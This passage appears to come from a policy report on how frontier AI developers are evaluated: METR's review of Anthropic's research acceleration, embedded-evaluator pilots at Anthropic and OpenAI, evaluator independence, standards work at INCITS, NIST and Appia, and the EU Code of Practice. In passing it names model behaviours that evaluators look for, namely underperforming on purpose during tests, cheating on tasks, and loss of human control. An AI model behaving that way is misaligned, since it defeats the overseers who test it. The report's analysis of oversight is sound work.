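In informal internal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them as much as 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them and because faster individuals do not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

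Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own work. That is plausible, but a company could use the same reason to hide almost anything about its research. A safety institute could check the redactions, much as McCaslin and colleagues propose for details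 left out of system cards.

The review is encouraging despite the redactions, because METR publicly disagreed with the company on an important point. SecureBio is reviewing the same risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". The two companies have since interpreted the promise quite differently.

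Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. McCandlish describes the study of AI research, which started earlier, as separate from this programme.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, with similar publication rights and much wider access.

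Requiring a company's approval to publish evaluations could give the public a distorted picture, even if every published report is accurate. Suppose ten evaluators examine a company and three reach unfavourable conclusions. If the company approves all seven favourable reports but only one unfavourable one, 12.5% of the published reports will be unfavourable, compared with 30% of all the evaluations.

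OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe some of the terms. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
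|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's risk-assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings on risks but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
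| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their full reasoning traces; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information; Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027.

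The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit. METR's estimate for Anthropic rose because it included unreleased models, and an evaluator could not have published that part of the result under Transluce's terms. The board committee would see it, but regulators and other companies might not.

Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

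METR intends to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access, but OpenAI has acknowledged that the work will be narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems. It plans to publish some of what it learns, but its work seems closer to consulting than to an independent check.

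Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that talking to employees helps evaluators find what they have missed. An evaluator who could talk to staff freely or read their messages might have learned of the warning signs in May, before the Hugging Face breach.

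OpenAI later fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for two of the outside investigators of that breach. Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

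Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but concluded that they did not meet Altman's commitment. That view seems fair, because the pilots give assessors more than a few days with a finished model, but OpenAI still mostly controls where they can look.

### How independent the evaluators are

Anthropic says evaluators should have no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Few organisations have both the expertise and complete independence. Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, thinks people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

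Accenture has the clearest commercial conflict. Anthropic pays it directly for the evaluations, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the laboratory it assesses. Companies in other industries pay their financial auditors too, so the fee alone need not disqualify Accenture. The joint business is harder to defend because a critical report could damage a product that Accenture helps sell.

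METR avoids taking fees from AI companies but still has ties to them. It relies on donations, including money from UK AISI, and AI companies give it access to models and free tokens. METR wrote in one report that this access, and its work with non-public models, encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a building with some staff from AI laboratories, and some people on the project behind the report had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since introduced a conflict-of-interest policy.

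These disclosures may make METR look less independent than an evaluator that publishes nothing about its ties. A standards committee should avoid rewarding evaluators for not disclosing their ties, perhaps by requiring all of them to answer the same questions about money, staff and personal relationships.

Companies also control future access to their models, so an evaluator that publishes a harsh report might get less time with the next model, or none. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator could protect the relationship without falsifying anything, by choosing a milder word or leaving a doubtful finding out of the summary.

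Independent testers also cannot learn much from a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research finds it very difficult to ensure that results generalize much beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, says that results become more variable as testers move from a single model to a complete system and then to several systems working together. Mallen nevertheless thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals.

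### Proposals for better checks

In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the developer's work, test the same claim by a different method, or supply expertise that the developer lacks.

An assessor can check a result by repeating the test, reviewing its design or following the reasoning from the evidence to the decision. Each approach can reveal different mistakes. Repeating the test can reveal a software error or show that a small change in the prompt alters the score. Reviewing the design might show that a test meant to measure weapons-making ability measures only general biology knowledge. Following the reasoning can show that a company has treated a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

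The Forum suggests concentrating repeat tests on results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. This would be a sensible rule for a standard, since a small error matters most near a threshold. But the Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", and it describes what member companies do or are considering, without setting requirements. It also says, correctly, that outside assessments cannot replace internal safety work, but it does not say how much outside work is enough.

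The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants auditors to examine AI companies' practices as well as their models. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched the non-profit in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). According to The Decoder, it had raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper led by AVERI, calls for auditors to have deep, secure access to non-public information. They would also examine how a company uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety.

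*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can support. They range from AAL-1, an audit of a system over a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally. OpenAI's pilots look closest to AAL-1, since they cover limited material for a fixed time.

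The levels could help a regulator see that two companies with "independent audits" had undergone very different checks. They would also give evaluators a reason to refuse work they couldn't do with the time and access they had. For example, a team with four days and no internal documents could decline to certify anything that required continuous access.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, publishes AEF-1, the standard that SecureBio used to disclose its terms. The standard sets "minimum operating conditions" and includes questions about the conditions of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. Transluce will use it to document its work at OpenAI. In SecureBio's case, AEF-1 let readers compare the time available with the time usually needed, but SecureBio still did the evaluation in four days. A regulator could give the standard some force by refusing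 to count an evaluation as independent evidence if it fell too far below the minimum.

Governments have also begun to publish guidance. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) issued a best-practice document for third-party evaluators. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute, INESIA, had already advised evaluators with limited time and access to start by identifying which results could affect a decision. SecureBio could use that advice to choose what to cut from a short test, but it would still have only four days.

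An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which would make evaluators less dependent on any single company. It suggests that the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the first money. But the Forum belongs to the companies, so a separate body would need to choose the evaluators and decide what they examine. The fund also could not make a company open its systems to evaluators.

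Kokotajlo thinks this will take a legal requirement that also specifies how extensive the evaluations must be. Without one, customers and insurers could demand audits, as The Decoder notes. An insurer would have a direct interest in a strict audit, because it would have to pay for some of the harm caused by problems the auditor missed.

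## How company practice becomes a formal standard

An insurer or regulator that wants the same evidence from every developer needs a shared text to refer to. Most of the detailed texts available are company policies, which each company can rewrite at any time. A formal standard is harder to change, and people outside the industry have a say in its wording, but it takes years to produce.

A current example is INCITS project 594202x, "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, develops American standards under accreditation from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). The "202x" in the project number is a placeholder for the year of publication.

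### From a company policy to ISO

After the first company frameworks appeared in late 2023, the Frontier Model Forum described its members' methods in a series of publications. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* lists a brief on the components of such frameworks from November 2024 and longer reports on assessments and thresholds from 2025. The national project came next, and ANSI called it "newly approved" in *Registration Is Open* on 19 May 2026, about two and a half years after the first company policies.

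On 16 June, in *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), ANSI invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to help shape standards for managing the risks of the most advanced general-purpose AI systems. The project covers the full process of managing risks to public safety and security, including new cyber and biological threats. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, publicly backed it. ANSI's programme for a July conference, *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as drawing on risk management processes that leading developers have published.

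Companies have less control over the text at each later stage, but they never lose their influence completely.

| Stage | Who controls the text | How a company can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Company practice | The company | It writes the policy |
| Industry report | The industry body and its member companies | Its staff supply examples and expertise |
| National project | The standards developer, here INCITS | It can propose a project and argue about the scope |
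| Draft | The committee's members | Its staff can write or edit sections |
| Comment and ballot | The committee's members, who vote | It can comment, and vote if it is a member |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies, which vote | It can send experts and help decide its country's vote |

When a standards developer starts a national project, ANSI publishes a notice, and anyone with a direct and material interest has 30 days to ask for information or comment. The committee then writes a draft, takes comments and votes. Under shared ISO and IEC rules, national bodies have 12 weeks to vote on a full international draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries participating in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.

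ITU's estimate of 18 to 36 months from proposal to publication suggests that INCITS will finish its framework between late 2027 and mid-2029. An international version would appear between 2029 and 2032 if work on it started only then and took as long again. By then, companies will probably have made several more revisions to the policies that the framework draws on.

### What has happened to the INCITS project since June

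The main public event since the June announcement was a panel at ANSI's summit in Denver on 29 July. Meserole moderated it, and the speakers came from NIST, Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley. INCITS had approved a project to write a framework, although ANSI's programme refers to a "newly approved framework". ANSI's report on the day's events, *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026), gives no date for a draft or a vote. In September, the Forum's list of latest news included nothing about the project.

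According to ANSI's report, speakers discussed how capability thresholds and threat modelling could substitute for data that does not yet exist. Both are partial substitutes, but neither can show that the remaining risk is low, which is the harder task for a developer that wants to release its model.

The speakers also considered how abstract a standard should be to last. A very abstract framework would last longest but might add little to ISO 31000. The committee could put the lasting duties in the framework and the tests in a separate document that it can revise more often.

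There is an obvious route to SC 42, the international committee on AI. According to INCITS's *AI*, its AI committee is also the US advisory group to SC 42, so it helps decide the American position on international drafts. When a developer starts a national project, it can also state on the notice form whether it intends to submit the standard to ISO or JTC 1, as the version used by the Acoustical Society of America shows. But ANSI's June announcement and July programme mention no plan to take 594202x to SC 42.

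Company practice might also reach SC 42 through projects already under way there. In *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026), NIST lists its contributions to SC 42, which include work on a series of AI testing standards with two parts on red-teaming. NIST is also the editor of a project on a common data format for AI incident reports.

### What the Forum asked NIST to change

Companies can influence a standard before any formal project exists. NIST is piloting "zero drafts", detailed proposals that it writes with public input and then submits to a standards body. NIST hopes this will produce standards faster and involve people who do not usually take part. The standards body will probably still change the text.

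One of the first two zero drafts covers AI testing. In its outline, the *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, NIST put specific testing methods in an appendix because they varied so much and some were immature. It asked reviewers whether to handle them differently and how the approach would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance.

In comments sent on 12 September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) mainly asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose AI. To explain why, it described a classifier that looks for pneumonia in X-ray images. Such a classifier accepts a narrow range of inputs and gives a narrow range of answers, so testers know fairly well what it can do and what might go wrong. A general-purpose model's abilities and risks are much harder to specify in advance.

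The Forum also asked NIST to:

- distinguish between a model and a system built on it, because the system usually has extra safeguards and may behave differently
- make clear whether the standard covers tests for conformity assessment as well as the tests that developers run for their own purposes
- explain how to measure marginal risk in comparison with other tools, including tools that do not use AI
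- set out how testers should involve specialists, such as virologists with practical laboratory experience
- feed the draft into SC 42, so that it extends existing international standards without displacing them.

Most of these changes would improve the standard. The distinction between models and systems is particularly useful, since testing one can give misleading results about the other. But the Forum also recommended its own reports as a source for the new appendix. Its request about marginal risk could also benefit its members if the standard let the baseline move with competitors' releases.

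It is not yet clear which of these requests NIST will accept. On 30 July 2026, more than ten months after the Forum's comments, NIST's project page still listed the testing document as an outline. *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026) listed it as one of two released zero drafts, but *AI Standards Zero Drafts* (Dunietz) described NIST as still turning its outlines into text. The draft NIST released in July covers public documentation of models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026).

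NIST now plans a general testing framework that will not focus on specific methods. The Forum may therefore get its distinction between models and systems but little detail on how to run, say, an uplift trial. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate draft that NIST is developing at the same time, with a four-stage method that helps organisations design their own evaluations.

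### The Appia Foundation's two layers

Some companies are also writing specifications outside the formal standards bodies. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the Appia Foundation on 17 June. Appia's 13 initial members include Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the testing company Nemko, as well as companies that use AI in their own products, such as Mastercard and Siemens.

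Appia plans to turn international standards and other established frameworks into criteria that an assessor can check. It divides its specifications into two layers. "Requirements and Guidance" covers what an organisation should do, and "Assessment Enablement" helps someone check whether the organisation has done it. For example, the first layer might require a developer to test its model against jailbreaks, and the second could specify the kinds of attack, the minimum number of attempts and the records the assessor needs to see.

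The specifications will come in modules, and organisations will assess only the parts relevant to their role. If a developer shows that its model meets a module's requirements, it can pass the evidence to companies that build on the model. These companies then don't have to assess the whole system from scratch. The Linux Foundation calls this "evidence pass-through".

The members have practical reasons to want this. A developer could answer the same questions once instead of separately for every customer. Its customers would get evidence they could not easily produce themselves. Armilla AI, another member, expects shared criteria to help insurers price AI risks. OpenAI wants reusable evidence to help institutions in different countries trust one another's work.

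Appia's specifications could reach many buyers before a formal standard exists. They might also become international standards later, since the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts Appia helps projects do this. But a standards committee may find it hard to change a specification that large companies already use in their contracts, even if it finds serious faults.

### What a hospital supplier could reuse

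Suppose a supplier sells hospitals a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's family doctor about treatment and medicines. The tool sends the patient's notes to another company's frontier model. The supplier cannot inspect how the developer trained that model or repeat its most expensive tests, so evidence from the developer would be valuable. But that evidence would only partly answer each question the hospital is likely to ask.

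| The hospital's question | Evidence from the model's developer | What the supplier still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone misuse the model? | Jailbreak tests and the safeguards active during them | Whether the supplier's instructions, tools or extra training weaken those safeguards |
| Are the summaries accurate? | Scores on general medical tasks | Errors and omissions with this hospital's notes |
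| Are patient records secure? | Checks on the developer's servers and staff access | The supplier's software and its connection to the records |
| Does the tool still work after an update? | Test results for the new version of the model | The complete tool running on that version |

Accuracy shows why the last column matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the summaries in the developer's test left out an important medicine. A hospital that produces 300 summaries a day might expect three such omissions daily. But if 40% of its notes contain local abbreviations that were missing from the developer's test, and the error rate is 4% for those notes and 1% for the rest, the overall rate is 2.2%. That is six or seven omissions a day, more than twice the number predicted from the reused evidence.

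The supplier can discover this only by testing the tool on the hospital's own notes. Even if it checked 300 representative summaries and found no omissions, it could say with 95% confidence only that the true omission rate was below about 1%, which still allows for nearly three omissions a day.

The risk also depends on how carefully staff check the tool's summaries. A careful doctor will catch many of the errors, but a tired one at the end of a shift may sign whatever the tool produces. The developer cannot measure this in its own tests. The Forum made the same general point when it told NIST that some risks "can only be meaningfully evaluated at the application layer".

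Reusing evidence can also spread a mistake. If 50 suppliers rely on one faulty jailbreak test, all 50 products may have the same weakness, and each supplier has a reason not to repeat the test. A specification could reduce this risk by giving reused evidence an expiry date and requiring the developer to warn every supplier when it finds an error. Otherwise, a supplier might keep showing hospitals a certificate for a test that the developer no longer trusts.

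### Who sits on the committees

Critics of industry involvement worry about capture, in which companies gain so much influence over the rules they must follow that the rules serve them instead of the public. The INCITS committee gives some grounds for this concern. INCITS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists 42 of the committee's participants as of April 2024, including five federal agencies, two universities and one non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Most of the others were companies. The committee's chair came from the firm CertientAI, and its other officers in May 2024 came from Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

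These lists are more than two years old and cover the committee's AI work in general, so the group writing 594202x may be more balanced. Its panel in July included a Berkeley researcher and a NIST scientist. ANSI's usual criterion for balance is that no single type of interest should hold a majority on the voting body, or more than a third if the standard is safety-related. So it could matter a great deal whether INCITS treats a framework for frontier AI risks as a safety standard.

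According to INCITS's *Where IT all begins*, any organisation or individual can become a member by signing an agreement and paying the fees, and small firms get the same vote as governments and large corporations. But a vote is only useful to a member who has read the drafts and attended the meetings, perhaps for two or three years. A large company can pay several people to do this, while a charity with one AI specialist would have to give up much of its other work. This helps explain ITU's finding that many civil-society groups cannot afford to take part fully.

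Large companies can also take part in standards work in several countries. The American list includes US businesses of Nokia, Hitachi and Mitsubishi Electric, all headquartered elsewhere. Each country has only one vote at ISO and IEC, but a multinational company can help prepare more than one country's vote.

Companies can also contribute to standards through the NIST AI Consortium, which has about 280 member organisations. One of its task groups works on the testing zero draft, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*. When NIST invited new members in May 2026, it planned to choose qualified applicants on a first-come, first-served basis, which favours organisations with staff who watch for such announcements. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST had not published records of the consortium's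 meetings or accomplishments. Without such records, outsiders would struggle to find out which member suggested a particular clause.

Influence at this early stage is valuable because the first draft determines much of the later discussion. A committee member who dislikes a definition has to propose a better one and persuade the others. Small wording changes can also matter. If "shall test before release" becomes "should test where appropriate", a company can meet the standard without running the test. Such a change may also affect a company's legal duties, since compliance with certain standards can count as evidence of compliance with European law.

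The company frameworks behind 594202x contain a lot of discretionary language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concludes that this language limits what regulators can verify, and that companies defer some details, which limits what anyone can assess before a risk appears. The study suggests that the frameworks may work better as internal tools than for holding companies to account. If the INCITS committee copied the frameworks' wording, it would write these weaknesses into a national standard.

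Defenders of industry involvement argue that outsiders do not know enough to write the rules alone, which is partly true. The people who run uplift trials and operate safeguards know which instructions a tester can follow and which would produce meaningless results. A committee that excluded them would lose the kind of advice the Forum gave NIST on models and systems.

But this argument applies to technical questions, and a standard also has to settle how much risk the public should accept. Knowing how to test a model for biological capabilities does not entitle a company to decide that. The Forum has taken a similar position, writing that acceptable trade-offs between risks and benefits require "inclusive public discourse and diverse stakeholder input". A committee could ask developers to propose the test methods and have a more balanced group set the limits. Members without a stake in the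 results would still need to understand the methods well enough to challenge them, as the US bank supervisors expected of people who reviewed a bank's models.

### Safety institutes as a technical voice

Government safety institutes could provide some of that expertise. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to do so because they are government bodies that employ technical experts, have a mandate to work internationally and can bring together the relevant organisations in their own countries.

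The paper considers three ways to organise this work. First, the institutes of countries that signed the Seoul Declaration, a statement from the 2024 summit, could cooperate on standards. The second option would bring together the United States and China, possibly with other Seoul signatories, and the third would be open to all countries. Cooperation among the Seoul signatories is probably the easiest to arrange because many of them already work together, but countries outside the group also vote at ISO. Working with China would add another country with leading AI developers, although the US and Chinese governments may share little about dangerous capabilities. A global group would have the best claim to represent everyone affected, but it would probably take the longest to agree on a text.

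The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has started to publish technical advice that a committee could use. Its name changed after an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. In October 2026, CAISSI and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that these draw partly on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely. On 24 November, CAISSI asked for comments on a further draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

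These documents are guidance, so a standards body would still have to adopt their content, and the institutes have limited power over that decision. NIST describes government agencies as "one set of stakeholders among many" in American standards development, and at ISO an institute usually has to work through its national delegation. Still, a committee member who doubts a company's proposal could cite a published government method that people outside the company developed and tested.

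The institutes are not neutral on every question, either. NIST's strategy supports an "industry-led, market-driven, and voluntary approach" to standards and promotes the adoption of American AI products. A government with those aims might prefer a lenient rule. The institutes also rely on companies for voluntary access to unreleased models, which could make them reluctant to criticise a developer openly.

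Standards committees could reduce this problem by asking institutes from several countries to review the same proposed test and publish their disagreements. The access agreements would also need to let the institutes describe, in general terms, the types of flaw they have found. Otherwise, an institute's expert might know from experience that a proposed test misses a dangerous failure but be unable to tell the committee why.

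## Laws that rely on developers' own assessments

Legislators have passed AI laws before standards committees have finished their work. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with similar aims. Under all of these laws, developers do most of the assessment themselves but can face penalties for breaking the rules.

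The AI Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the request of the European Commission. A developer that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that regulators assume it meets the duties the standard covers. No such standard exists yet for the most advanced models. Until one does, developers can show that they comply by using the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice or another adequate method.

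The Code carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that signatories get a presumption of conformity. Signing should make a developer's dealings with the regulator easier, but the Commission could still find that a signatory has broken the law.

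### How experts and companies shaped the Code

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting in September 2024, including developers, civil-society groups, copyright holders and academics. Developers could also discuss the text with the experts in separate workshops during each of the four drafting rounds. The experts received 354 written submissions on the first draft and published the final version on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned.

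Several of the experts had studied these problems. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the three working groups behind the safety chapter. The vice-chairs included Marta Ziosi, who compared company frameworks with ISO's risk standards, and Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations.

The companies' most important contribution to the Code may have been its basic design. Developers had been publishing safety frameworks since 2023, and the Code turns a version of that practice into a commitment. Its simplified treatment of models no riskier than an earlier one also resembles the relative capability assessments that Frontier Model Forum members use.

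Companies also pushed for weaker requirements. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence, concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the process and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* complained that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

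These critics were arguing for a position, but the Commission itself confirms that developers had extra workshops. These made sense for technical questions, but less sense for deciding how much risk the public should accept.

The public record does not show how much the lobbying changed the text. The third draft, described in the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), had sharper reporting commitments instead of key performance indicators, which could have given the regulator fixed measures of compliance. Mandatory outside assessment before release, which the think tank interface considered the most contested measure, remained, but with exceptions.

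### Who signed

By 1 August 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu.ai are not on the list.

Developers that don't sign the Code must still obey the AI Act, but they have to show the Commission that their own method is adequate instead of relying on a recognised one. Signatories can continue to influence how the Code works in practice through a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that aims to make companies' use of the Code consistent.

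The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts say they expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 developers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations). The experts warned that hundreds of models might exceed this threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to adjust the rules so that they continued to cover only the most advanced models.

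### From framework to release decision

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework that describes its risk tiers, the safeguards each tier requires and the people responsible. The framework also estimates when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. The developer sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year after release and records any occasions when it failed to follow the framework.

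For each model, the developer then has to identify the risks. Four are compulsory:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. This requirement goes beyond the fixed lists of risks in most company frameworks. Those frameworks also tend not to focus on manipulation.

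To analyse a risk, the developer gathers outside evidence, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and tests the model. Testers must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and must try to prevent it from underperforming on purpose. The developer then estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can express these in numbers or in words such as "unlikely" and "high", so a regulator may have the same trouble interpreting a Model Report that readers have with Anthropic's "very unlikely".

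The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on capabilities, and they must include at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must also add a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. If the risk is too high, it must restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

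The Code does not set the acceptable level of risk or the size of the margin. Suppose a developer's limit is a 50% success rate on a simulated cyberattack, and its model succeeds in 3 of 10 runs, or 30%. If the developer adds a margin of ten percentage points, the result is 40% and the model passes. If it instead uses the top of the 95% confidence interval, about 60%, the model fails. The developer would have to justify its choice, but it could probably defend either.

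Developers would find parts of this process familiar, since most company frameworks already set capability thresholds and name the people who make the decision. They have less practice in estimating probability and severity. The Code requires the most effort on these steps, which developers' own policies had covered in the least detail.

### What the regulator gets to see

The developer explains in a Model Report for the AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes all test results relevant to understanding the risks and describes how testers elicited the model's abilities and scored its answers. For each relevant test, the developer supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more.

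These requirements cover several of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in system cards. They also give a trusted reader, the regulator, information that would be dangerous to publish. The developer can redact the regulator's copy only where national security law requires it.

The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks and can remove sensitive commercial information. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* still describes the summaries as a significant improvement, because some companies had published no framework and many model cards omitted safety evaluations.

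The developer must supply a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the report is not an application for permission. The AI Office may accept a shorter interim report and allow up to 15 more business days for the full one, so it might first read the complete evidence three weeks after customers start using the model. For its most capable models, the developer normally updates the report at least every six months. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the safety case, it must finish a new assessment before releasing the change.

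### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model. The evaluators should get enough information, computing power and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most tests, but SecureBio had only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra.

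An independent evaluator must not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in its management, and must be free from the developer's control. This rules out a firm that depends on one laboratory's fees, but may not rule out a large consultancy such as Accenture, which could argue that it does not depend on Anthropic even though the two companies run a joint business. Much will depend on how strictly the AI Office interprets the further requirement for suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

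The first of two exceptions lets a developer skip outside evaluation if it looks for qualified evaluators early and fails to appoint any, although it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The Code's example of an early search is a public call open for 20 business days. The exception is practical because qualified evaluators are scarce. But a developer could make a search fail by offering unattractive terms, so the AI Office would need to see the terms as well as the call.

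The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Small capability gains don't disqualify a model if they add no material risk. Anthropic's finding that Opus 5.5 "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 would not obviously meet this test by itself.

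A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment, but any model on the market before the Code's publication can also qualify if the developer knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Some older models can therefore serve as evidence of safety without having met the Code's requirements. It is also unclear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation because it was compared with a reference model can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases in risk might accumulate as they do with a moving baseline.

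After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, again except those that count as similarly safe. They cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access have less protection, since they need the company's approval to publish.

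### Deadlines for reporting incidents

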